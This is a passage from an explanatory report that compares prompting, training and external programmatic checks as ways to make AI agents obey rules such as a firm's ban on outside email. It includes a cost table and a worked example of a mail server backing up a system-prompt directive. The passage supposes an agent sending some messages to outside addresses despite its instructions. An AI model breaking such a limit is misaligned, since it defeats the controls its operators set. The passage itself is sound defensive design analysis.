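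In Sharma's experiment, 88% of the checks needed no model at run time. The proportion would be lower for ordinary rules files, because a model wrote the experiment's files from existing documentation and the settings of checking tools. Voria and colleagues used files from real projects and could script only a minority of the instructions.

Writing a check also requires deciding what the directive means. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three alternative tools everywhere in the project. The wholesale firm would similarly have to decide whether to include the haulage subsidiary's domain in the server's list of permitted domains. The server would then apply that decision to every model, a consistency that wording alone could not guarantee.

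### How the methods compare

| | Prompting | Training | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low for a short text, which the model reads in every session | High at first, with nothing extra to read afterwards | Someone must write, test and run the check |
| Portability | Anyone can paste the text into another model, but its effect may change | Each model needs its own training | Works with any model, but only on the system it was built for |
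| Ease of change | Edit the text and start a new session | Train and test the model again | Edit and test the program |
| Main weakness | Deletion, fading and override | Side effects, and little evidence on exact rules | Misses anything the program can't detect |

When a directive is short, saving prompt tokens is a weak reason to train it into a model. Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens of training text for each persona in each model. A 20-token directive would have to appear in a model's context 700,000 times to use as many. Training makes more sense for a developer who wants one broad character in every conversation than for a firm whose rule about outside email may change next month.

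For that firm, the best arrangement is probably to block outside addresses at the mail server and also keep the directive in the system prompt. The agent then has the limit in context when it plans its work, so it is less likely to promise a customer an email that the server will reject. If the agent tries to send 5% of its messages outside despite the prompt, and the server catches 98% of those, only 0.1% of all messages get through. That calculation assumes the server is equally likely to catch any attempt, which would be false if the agent's usual mistake were to write to an internal address that automatically forwards to a customer.
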